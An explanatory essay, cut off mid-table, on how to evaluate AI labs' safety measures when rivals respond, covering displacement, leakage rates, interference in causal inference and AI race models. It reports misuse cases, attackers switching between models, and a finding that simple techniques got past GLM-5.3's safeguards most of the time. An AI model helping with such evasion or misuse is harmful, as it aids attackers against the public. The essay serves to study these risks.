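# Evaluating AI Safety Measures Across Competing Labs: Spillovers, Displacement and Price Effects

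## What an evaluation of a single lab leaves out

AI companies take many steps to make their systems safer, such as testing models before release, refusing some requests and keeping some models from the public. They could also, in principle, pause training new ones. Evaluating such a step across competing labs means estimating how it changes total risk after rivals, customers and suppliers have adjusted to it. The evidence a company publishes about itself covers only what changed on its own systems. That change can differ greatly from the change in total risk because the companies sell similar products to the same people, and a user whom one company turns away can often go to another.

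A case from late 2025 shows the difficulty. In mid-October a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked the chatbot to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The plan included hostile comments from fake social media accounts and complaints to politicians in the names of invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, already under way. OpenAI banned the account. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the case and concludes that the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

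By OpenAI's own figures the refusal was a success, because ChatGPT planned one fewer influence operation than it might have. But the number of influence operations worldwide seems to have stayed the same. Nobody outside the operation knows what replaced ChatGPT, if anything did. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operators' own machines, but an organisation with hundreds of staff could also have written the plan by hand. The campaign achieved little. Its YouTube videos drew single-digit views, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on one art-sharing site had 108. A plan written with ChatGPT might have done better, in which case the refusal did some good, but we can't tell from this case.

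Other investigators have seen users try several models more openly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes an attacker observed in May 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker ran DeepSeek as an autonomous operator, set up four other Chinese models, and made limited use of tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, apparently to compare them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had noted that such actors "hop between models", and Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each caught the same actor on their own systems.

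Each company therefore sees only part of the activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them, a case of illicit distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which have extra safeguards. This low count is consistent with attackers giving up because of the safeguards, but also with attackers switching to weaker Claude models or to another company's models. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they cannot be used to estimate the rate of misuse.

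### The basic terms

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A *safety measure* is any step a lab takes to reduce risk, such as a testing rule, a release decision or a pause.

A *partial-equilibrium evaluation* of a measure holds rivals' conduct and market prices fixed. Counting only the harmful requests that ChatGPT refused is one example. The *ecosystem effect* is the total change in the outcome across all labs after rivals and markets have responded. For the refusal in the Takaichi case, it would be the change in influence operations conducted with all companies' models.

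A *spillover* is any effect of one lab's measure on another lab's conduct or outcomes, and it can be beneficial. In 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed public downloads of its model GLM-5.3 by two weeks for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic already required organisations to register before using their models most capable of security exploits. The delay was a spillover if their example prompted it, but not if Z.ai was responding independently to the same danger.

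*Displacement* is a spillover in which activity that one lab gives up moves to another, as when Claude refuses to help an attacker, who then completes the attack with DeepSeek. A *price effect* is a spillover that works through the price of AI services, compute (the chips and data centres that run AI) or researchers' labour. For example, a lab that pauses training and rents out its idle chips makes it cheaper for rivals to train.

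Displacement is usually partial. The leakage rate is the share of a lab's own reduction in harm that is offset by increases elsewhere, and it can exceed 100 per cent if users move to a model with weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. When users run such a model on their own machines, no company's investigators can see what they do with it. OpenAI could follow the Takaichi campaign largely because the user kept coming back to ChatGPT for editing.

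### The competing labs in December 2026

The *lab ecosystem* is the competing labs and the customers, researchers, chip and data-centre suppliers, investors and regulators that link them. The three leading labs are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access to their models and keep the trained parameters, or weights, private. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score maintained by the research group Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the lead since February. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

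Behind them is a larger group of developers that publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the prominent models are Chinese, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. Amazon's Ergo is the strongest American model in this group. The newsletter Interconnects AI counted only four substantive providers of closed models and described competition among open-weight developers as brutal. Because so few companies are at the front, each is large enough for its decisions to affect the others.

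Customers are the most direct link between labs. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro in October at $2 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $10 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the two models at 55 and 58 respectively. Willison, a software developer, tried the new model with a command that works on any service built to OpenAI's interface. A developer with such tools can change supplier by entering a new address, key and model name.

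Labs affect one another because they compete for a limited supply of compute. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the earlier version, on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had outrun its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights lets other organisations host the model, so its use can grow beyond what the developer's own capacity allows. The shortage is uneven. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

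Knowledge spreads between labs when researchers change employers or read what other labs publish. In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released its R1 model, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collection already included an analysis of how R1 worked and what it had cost to train. Law also connects the labs, but the US Congress can regulate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google far more easily than it can regulate Moonshot, and no regulator can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

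### How far open-weight models lag

How much a displaced user loses depends on the quality of the next-best model, which is the best open-weight model if every closed lab refuses that user. Analysts express the gap between closed and open-weight models as a lag, the time since closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for each open-weight model from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, and Amazon Ergo scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

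The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since then. Raschka could compare only public models, and labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The estimated lag is longer for cybersecurity. On 16 October, Epoch AI published a comparison by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry. Barry's summary, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag of slightly older open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

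| Estimate | Open-weight models | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the most capable since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

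The general and cyber figures are compatible because they rest on different tests, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were not yet public when Epoch AI made its cyber estimate. The relevant figure for an evaluation is the one for the harm being studied, because an attacker looking for software flaws has a different next-best option from a student looking for an essay.

A lag of months also limits what a lab can gain by restricting a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyber exploits by itself. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between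 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the sequence of releases is not in doubt. The restriction gave defenders a head start of some months. How much harm followed after that is in dispute. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by an earlier judgement that an open-weight Mythos would have been tolerable, but admitted being nervous about it after October's wave of critical software flaws.

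### A precedent from economics

Economists met the same problem when they studied college tuition. The usual way to predict the effect of a national subsidy is to compare enrolment in places with different tuition fees and apply the measured response to the whole country. In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), Heckman, Lochner and Taber calculated how this prediction changes when wages can move. They built a simulated economy, matched it to US data from the mid-1980s, and raised the tuition subsidy by $500, funded by a proportional tax.

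With wages held fixed, the subsidy's predicted effect was a 5.3 per cent rise in college attendance. When wages could adjust, the predicted rise was only 0.46 per cent, about 91 per cent smaller. The subsidy draws people into college, and the extra graduates compete for the same jobs, which narrows the gap between graduates' wages and those of people with only a high-school education. That makes college less worth attending, so many of the people the subsidy would have attracted stay away. A comparison between towns misses this, because a few more graduates in one town hardly affect what graduates earn nationally.

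In the simulation, enrolment hardly moved even in the short run when students anticipated the fall in graduate wages, but early enrolment came much closer to the fixed-wage prediction when they did not. Similarly, figures collected soon after an AI lab adopts a safety measure may resemble the partial-equilibrium answer only because rivals and customers have not yet reacted.

The subsidy also affected people who did not change their plans. To make this effect easier to see, Heckman and colleagues simulated a much larger subsidy of $5,000. People who would have skipped college with or without the subsidy earned $9,512 more over their lives (in 1995 dollars, discounted to the present), because workers like them had become scarcer. People who would have attended either way earned $7,654 less. Both figures leave out the higher taxes, which more than offset the first group's gain, and the subsidy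 itself, which left the second group slightly better off. Neither group could therefore serve as an unaffected comparison group. An analyst who compares a cautious lab with its rivals faces the same problem, since the rivals may be serving the customers it turned away.

All these numbers come from a model, and the 91 per cent figure doesn't tell us how large the effect would be in AI. A labour market has millions of participants, none of whom can change wages alone, whereas there are only a few frontier labs and they watch one another closely. A rival may imitate a cautious lab as well as profit from it, and if it does, the total effect would be larger than the effect inside the first lab.

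### Three kinds of measure, and the steps of an evaluation

How others respond is likely to depend on what the lab does. A *safety practice*, such as a refusal rule or a test before release, changes one company's product, and rivals can copy it or win over customers who dislike it. An *open-weight release* lets others download and run the model. Researchers can examine it and defenders can use it, but attackers can use it too. Any company with enough chips can also sell access to it, which tends to push prices down. In a *pause*, a lab temporarily stops some of its training or releases, and competitors may try to take its customers, chips and staff.

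The evaluator first defines the effect by specifying the outcome, the period and the comparison. The evaluator then predicts how rivals will respond, given their incentives, and chooses an empirical design that works with only a handful of labs. The next step is to measure each channel, from rivals' safety practices to the markets for compute and researchers, and the last is to add the results so that each change counts once. For example, if a user leaves for a rival because it cut its price, the evaluator must not count the move as both displacement and a price effect.

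## Define the effect before measuring it

To find out what a refusal rule achieved, an evaluator has to compare the world with the rule to a world without it. Statisticians describe this comparison with *potential outcomes*. Let Y(1) be the harm that people do with a lab's model if the lab adopts the rule, and Y(0) the harm if it does not. The effect of the rule is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two happens, so the evaluator has to estimate the other, for instance from similar labs that made the opposite choice.

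Giving each lab just two potential outcomes assumes that the harm at one lab doesn't depend on what the other labs do. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption *interference*. Most drug trials don't have it, because one patient's blood-pressure pill doesn't affect another patient. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran, 2014) gives vaccination as an example of interference. A vaccinated person may no longer infect a neighbour, so the neighbour's health depends on someone else's treatment. The assumption also fails for AI labs, because of displacement.

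Suppose there are three labs, A, B and C. Let A(a, b, c) be the harm from lab A's model, where a, b and c are each 1 if that lab adopts the practice and 0 if it doesn't. Lab A has eight potential outcomes instead of two, and with n labs it would have 2 to the power n. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, point out that this leaves no single obvious effect to estimate. "The effect of A's practice" is undefined until the evaluator specifies what B and C do when A adopts the practice and what they do when it doesn't.

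### A worked example

Each of the three labs starts with a risk index of 10. The index could be the expected number of serious incidents per year, which can be added across labs. Lab A adopts a practice that cuts its own index to 6. Some of the users it turns away go to B and C, whose indices rise to 11 each.

A partial-equilibrium evaluation looks only at lab A: A(1, 0, 0) − A(0, 0, 0) = 6 − 10 = −4. The ecosystem effect adds up all three labs: (6 + 11 + 11) − (10 + 10 + 10) = −2. The other labs' rise of 2 offsets half of lab A's reduction of 4, so the leakage rate is 50 per cent. The three numbers fit together in one formula:

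ecosystem effect = own effect × (1 − leakage rate)

Now suppose that B copies the practice because A adopted it. B's index falls to 6, and the users whom both labs turn away can go only to lab C. C's index then depends on how many of them do. If A and B each still send only 1 point of harm to C, C rises to 12 and the total falls by 6. If the users who would have moved between A and B all go to C instead, C rises to 14 and the total falls by 4.

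| Labs with the practice | A | B | C | Total | Change | Leakage from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | | |
| A alone | 6 | 11 | 11 | 28 | −2 | 50% |
| A, then B copies; some users give up | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 | −6 | −50% |
| A, then B copies; those users go to C | 6 | 6 | 14 | 26 | −4 | 0% |
| All three, under a common rule | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | −12 | |

A negative leakage rate means that the rivals' indices fell on balance, so the practice's benefits outside lab A outweighed the harm from displaced users. An evaluator who counted only the rise at lab C would miss that net benefit.

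The last row is a *common rule*, a restriction that binds every competing lab equally. We can also measure the share of a common rule's gain that one lab achieves alone. Lab A achieves 2 of the 12 points, or 17 per cent, although it has a third of the market. If B copies, the share is between 33 and 50 per cent. If some users give up each time, the first lab to adopt the practice lowers the total by 2, the second by a further 4 and the third by a further 6, because each new adopter also refuses users whom the others turned away. A lab that considers only the small gain from going first will therefore undervalue the practice.

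In this example, B's decision is part of the effect. *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (2025) covers cases like this, where a unit's outcome depends on both the intervention and how other units respond to it. The ecosystem effect is therefore the total over all labs when A adopts and rivals respond, minus the total when A doesn't adopt and rivals respond to that instead. If B would have adopted the practice anyway, then without A's adoption B has an index of 6 and A and C have 11 each, for a total of 28. A's adoption therefore lowers the total by 28 − 24 = 4 points, rather than the full 6.

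### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

Epidemiologists worked on this problem early because vaccines protect people who don't receive them. Britain began vaccinating children against meningococcal C disease in 1999 and reached about 75 per cent of them. According to VanderWeele and colleagues, the disease rate among unvaccinated children and adolescents then fell by 67 per cent.

In 2008 the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four average effects for such cases. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) explains three of them by comparing population P, which has a vaccination programme, with population N, which does not. Y(1, P) is the average outcome of vaccinated people in P, Y(0, P) that of unvaccinated people in P, and Y(0, N) that of unvaccinated people in N. Y(P) and Y(N) are the averages over everyone in each population.

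The table applies the four definitions to the three labs and to a hypothetical cholera trial that Hudgens and Halloran built from real data. In the trial, 50 per cent of people get the vaccine under P and 30 per cent under N. Exactly one lab adopts the practice under P, and none does under N. Negative numbers are reductions.

| Effect | Formula | Cholera cases per 1,000 people a year | Risk index per lab |
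|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Y(1, P) − Y(0, P) | −1.30 | 6 − 11 = −5 |
| Indirect | Y(0, P) − Y(0, N) | −2.81 | 11 − 10 = +1 |
| Total | Y(1, P) − Y(0, N) | −4.11 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Overall | Y(P) − Y(N) | −2.37 | 9.33 − 10 = −0.67 |

The total effect is always the sum of the direct and indirect effects. It covers only those who receive the treatment, while the overall effect covers the whole population. Multiplying the labs' overall effect of −0.67 by three gives the ecosystem effect of −2. These names vary between fields. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* lists "composite" as another name for the total effect, and warns that researchers who study mediation use "direct" and "indirect" to mean something else.

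The direct effect of −5 is larger than the 4 points by which lab A reduced its index, because it compares A with rivals whose indices A caused to rise. Hu and colleagues criticise the 2008 definition because, when the number of adopters is fixed, whenever one lab doesn't adopt, another does, so the comparison mixes two changes. This can badly mislead an evaluator, since a lab looks safer relative to its competitors the more harm it shifts onto them. If the users A turned away had raised B and C to 13 each, A would look 7 points safer than its rivals, even though the total would have risen from 30 to 32.

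*Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?* (Demiroglu, 2026) shows how large such errors can be in a simulated market. Four firms learn by trial and error how much to produce, and some of them receive a subsidy. Subsidising one firm, with its rivals' subsidies unchanged, raises its profit by 125 units. Subsidising all four raises each firm's profit by only 46, because they all produce more and the price falls. Standard statistical comparisons of subsidised and unsubsidised firms in the same market give about 151, more than three times the effect of subsidising everyone. A gap remains with eight firms, where subsidising one raises its profit by 88 and subsidising all raises each firm's profit by 19. These are profits under a single set of assumptions, so the ratios can't be applied to AI safety, but the number of frontier labs is similarly small.

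Hu and colleagues define the indirect effect differently, as the effect of one lab's treatment on the combined outcomes of all the other labs, rather than the effect of the others on one lab. For lab A this is +2, and adding the effect on A itself, −4, gives the ecosystem effect directly. They define both effects as averages over a randomised experiment and prove that, when each unit's treatment is independently randomised, the two sum to the effect of slightly raising every unit's probability of treatment. Labs don't adopt safety practices at random, however. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) distinguishes such averages from comparisons between two specified allocations. Someone evaluating a real decision usually wants the second kind, which compares what happens if this lab adopts the practice with what happens if it doesn't, given how its actual rivals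 would respond.

### Four choices that can reverse the verdict

Even with the right formula, two careful evaluators can reach opposite conclusions about the same measure if they choose a different outcome, boundary, time horizon or counterfactual. They should commit to these choices before they see the data, because afterwards they can too easily pick the ones that make the lab look good.

The outcome that evaluators measure can be labs' conduct, the pace of capability progress, realised harm or the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that B copies A's refusal rule but C refuses nothing, and the users who end up at C push its index to 20. The rule succeeds on conduct, since two of three labs now follow it, but fails on harm, because the total has risen from 30 to 32. A pause can also slow development of the most capable models while making the world more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible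 Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic, which would lose money by pausing, adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so its argument is a forecast.

Probabilities of catastrophe at different labs don't simply add up. If each of three labs independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 27.1 per cent. If lab A's practice changes the three chances to 6, 11 and 11 per cent, the overall chance becomes 25.5 per cent, a fall of 1.6 points rather than the 2 points that addition suggests. But the labs' failures may have a common cause, such as a flaw in a training method that they all use. In the extreme case, where a catastrophe at a safer lab only ever happens alongside one at the riskiest lab, the overall chance equals that of the riskiest lab,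 so it rises from 10 to 11 per cent.

**The boundary.** A government may care mainly about companies it can regulate, but users can switch to foreign models. If a fourth developer, D, publishes its model's weights abroad, and users leaving A raise D's index from 10 to 13, the total for A, B and C still falls by 2, but the total for all four rises by 1. Even this wider boundary may be too narrow. Anthropic argued in a 2026 statement on open-weight models that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret for the Chinese military. A survey of public models would miss it. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) describes a similar problem with urban renewal, which may draw capital to one town from others, so its overall effect is ambiguous.

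The measured effect depends on the **time horizon**, because users can switch models in minutes, whereas laws take years. Suppose lab A's practice raises B and C to 12.5 each in the first year, and the total rises by 1. In the second year, legislators who have seen the practice work impose it on everyone, and the total falls to 12 below its starting level. The practice looks harmful over one year but strongly beneficial over two. Withholding a model can show the opposite pattern, looking beneficial at first but less so once users get an equivalent a few months later.

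Companies often report *marginal risk*, the difference between a model's risk and some counterfactual baseline, instead of absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the models available at some past date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. If a new model has a risk index of 8, its predecessor had 6 and a rival's has 10, the new model is 2 points riskier than its predecessor but 2 points safer than the rival's. A competitor's model is also a moving baseline, and Williams and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company accepts a small increase relative to the others and the increases accumulate. Using a fixed date as the baseline would expose the accumulated increase. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*,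 Anthropic's August 2026 report gives both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given that other developers exist, which at least lets readers see how much the choice between them matters.

### "If we do not do it, someone else will"

People in AI often argue that restraint by one lab or one country is pointless. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said one of AI companies' motives is the belief that "somebody else will". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, applying the argument to countries: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

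In the terms above, this is a claim that the leakage rate is 100 per cent. Others cause all the harm the lab avoids, so the ecosystem effect is zero. Restraint would then be useless, but going ahead wouldn't be beneficial, since the total harm is the same either way. To show that going ahead is *safer*, the lab would have to show that leakage exceeds 100 per cent, which is what Anthropic's argument about a lone pause amounts to.

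The claim that leakage is 100 per cent normally rests on four premises:

- Rivals offer a close substitute, and everyone the lab turns away uses it.
- They offer it without delay.
- Their safeguards are neither stronger nor weaker.
- The lab's decision changes neither its rivals' conduct nor the law.

If only displacement matters, the leakage rate is the share of harmful activity that moves elsewhere, multiplied by the harm it does there relative to the harm it did before. If 80 per cent moves to a model that is half as useful to attackers, leakage is 40 per cent. The share that moves depends on supply and demand in the case of compute, and on who would fill the job in the case of a researcher thinking of resigning.

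A model is more likely to have close substitutes for some harms than for others. A determined attacker will try several models, but someone who receives dangerous health advice from a chatbot might never have looked for a worse one. Williams and colleagues make this point about labs that lower their safeguards because a rival's are weaker. Lowering them leaves total risk unchanged only if that risk doesn't grow with the number of people who use unsafe models, and for accidents such as bad medical advice it probably does. They add that models can compound one another's risks, because a person can combine two models with different strengths to do what neither could do alone.

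Delay lowers leakage even when every user eventually finds a substitute. If an equivalent model arrives after six months and all the activity then moves to it, leakage is 50 per cent over one year and 90 per cent over five. The benefit of the delay depends on how people use it. For example, an attacker with a later model cannot exploit any vulnerability that defenders fixed during their head start with Claude Mythos Preview.

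Differences in safeguards can raise or lower leakage. If the same 80 per cent of activity moves to a model whose weak safeguards let it do one and a half times the harm, leakage is 120 per cent and the lab's restraint has increased total harm. This is a serious argument for careful labs to keep serving customers, but a lab can't make it if its own refusals are easy to get around.

The premise about influence is the hardest to test and possibly the most important. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. These frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act. Some of the companies might have written such a policy anyway, and publishing a framework is a change in conduct that may or may not have reduced harm. Still,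 an evaluator who assumes that one lab's decisions don't influence others would have to explain this history.

Even if each lab's leakage is 100 per cent because the others would step in, a common rule that binds them all has no leakage among them, so the argument fails for the labs as a group. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, and its policy separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy also contains commitments for cases where the argument's premises fail. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and to delay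 until it can.

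## Predict how rivals will respond

In the three-lab example, lab A's practice lowered the total risk index by 2 if rivals carried on as before and by as much as 6 if lab B copied it. Someone judging a measure in advance therefore has to predict how rivals will respond. Economists do this with game theory, writing down what each firm wants and working out what it would choose given the others' choices.

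A *best-response curve* shows how much caution lab B would choose for each level of caution at lab A. If the curve slopes upward, B becomes more cautious when A does, and economists call the two labs' caution levels *strategic complements*. If it slopes downward, B becomes less cautious when A becomes more cautious, and their caution levels are *strategic substitutes*.

Suppose caution is the percentage of compute that a lab spends on safety, and labs A and B both start at 20. If their caution levels are complements, each lab might spend 10 points plus half of what the other spends. If they are substitutes, each might spend 30 points minus half of what the other spends. A's board then decides to spend 6 points more than its old rule would require. In both cases A ends up at 28 rather than 26, because it also responds to B's change. But B rises to 24 with complements and falls to 16 with substitutes.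 If a point of safety spending lowers risk by the same amount at either lab, the leakage rate is −50 per cent with complements and +50 per cent with substitutes.

When one AI lab slows down, a rival may slow down too because it feels less need to hurry, or it may speed up because it sees a chance to take the lead. Formal models show which facts about the labs determine the rival's response.

### A race in which safety costs speed

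Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning the speed it could reach without precautions, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The model also includes *enmity*, which measures how much teams mind losing. At an enmity of 0.4, a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

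Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the solution for teams that know one another's capabilities. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, enmity is 0.4 and the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.2, for a payoff of about s − 0.2. If it accepts defeat, it gets 0.6 × s. The two payoffs are equal at s = 0.5, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

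*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's margin shrinks. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average risk of disaster is 83 per cent with two teams and 92 per cent with five. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other.

Bova and colleagues use the model to study a *windfall clause*, a promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If all teams pledge half the prize, and dislike the donation as much as a rival's victory, the effective enmity in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The leader then raises its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The pledge reduces risk only by changing what competitors have to gain from cutting corners, so an evaluation that held their conduct fixed would show no benefit.

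### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as humans. Safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

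They also find that firms expect to gain from AGI only below a critical market size, and that above it they race even though they expect to lose. To see how this can be rational, suppose (with invented numbers) that AGI has an even chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 12, and otherwise earns the winner 40. With two equally matched firms, each expects to win 10 and lose 6, a net gain of 4. With five, each expects to win 4 and lose 6, a net loss of 2. But a firm that drops out while the other four continue expects to lose 6, because the catastrophe would hit it too, so it does better to stay in.

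The effect of restricting resources such as compute also depends on the market's size. In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of doom below the critical size and raise it above. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's school, UChicago Harris (2026), explains that firms with few competitors may use extra resources to improve safety as well as capability. In such a market, a cap on compute could delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

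In this model, a firm that credibly commits to more caution leads its competitors to slow down too. This can happen, for example, in a race where each firm's chance of finishing first equals its share of total speed. If its rival's speed is 10, a firm that accelerates from 10 to 11 raises its chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 per cent, a gain of 2.4 points. If the rival has committed to speed 5, the same acceleration adds only 2.1 points. The firm also already has a 67 per cent chance of winning at speed 10, so it gains more from its own safety work, which is now more likely to determine whether it survives to enjoy the prize.

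The commitment has to be credible because a firm that has only announced caution would often profit from speeding up again once its rivals slow down. Rivals who foresee this have no reason to respond. A measure that is hard to reverse is therefore more likely to influence competitors than one a lab can drop without notice.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the bleaker conclusion that making a catastrophe worse doesn't deter anyone from deploying AGI. In Tan's model, two players choose when to deploy, and a catastrophe harms both equally, whoever causes it. Each player expects the same harm from deploying as from waiting, so the harm doesn't affect the choice. A worse catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. This result holds only if waiting does little to lower the shared risk, because the other player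 will deploy regardless.

### How much the contest adds

Gan (2026) quantifies these incentives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers N competing labs during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5 per cent of its compute into safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Every lab's compute doubles every six months, whatever share it chooses.

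In this setting, each month that a capable model is in use carries some risk, and so does each step of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces both risks. A slower lab therefore reaches each level of capability with more knowledge, but it spends more months exposed to danger at that level.

A lab's payoff has three factors:

payoff = chance of no catastrophe × e^(−rT) × (B + Mw)

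T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and r is its discount rate, 0.25 per cent a month. B is what each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, M is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and w is the lab's chance of winning that prize. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's payoff. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard H, where the chance of no catastrophe is e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

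Arriving early improves w. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^k, where k is the *contest sensitivity*. Gan sets k at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two otherwise equal rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if it had no head start.

Now consider a lab that could finish one month sooner by doing more research. Let V be the hazard this would add if every lab did it. Gan calls V the value of a month, since it is also the hazard that a month's delay would remove. The lab weighs one cost against two gains, each as a proportion of its payoff:

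- **Hazard.** The lab runs only one of the N frontiers, so its acceleration adds V/N to the industry's hazard.
- **Discounting.** The lab collects its payoff a month earlier, which is worth r.
- **The prize.** When all labs are level, a month's head start raises the lab's chance of winning by k(N − 1)/N². Multiplying by M and dividing by the lab's current stake, B + M/N, gives a gain of k(N − 1)p/N. Here p = M/(M + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

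The lab stops accelerating when V/N = r + k(N − 1)p/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the *racing hurdle*, the hazard reduction a month of delay must deliver before a racing lab will accept it:

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p

With three labs and a prize worth half the industry's value, the hurdle has these parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
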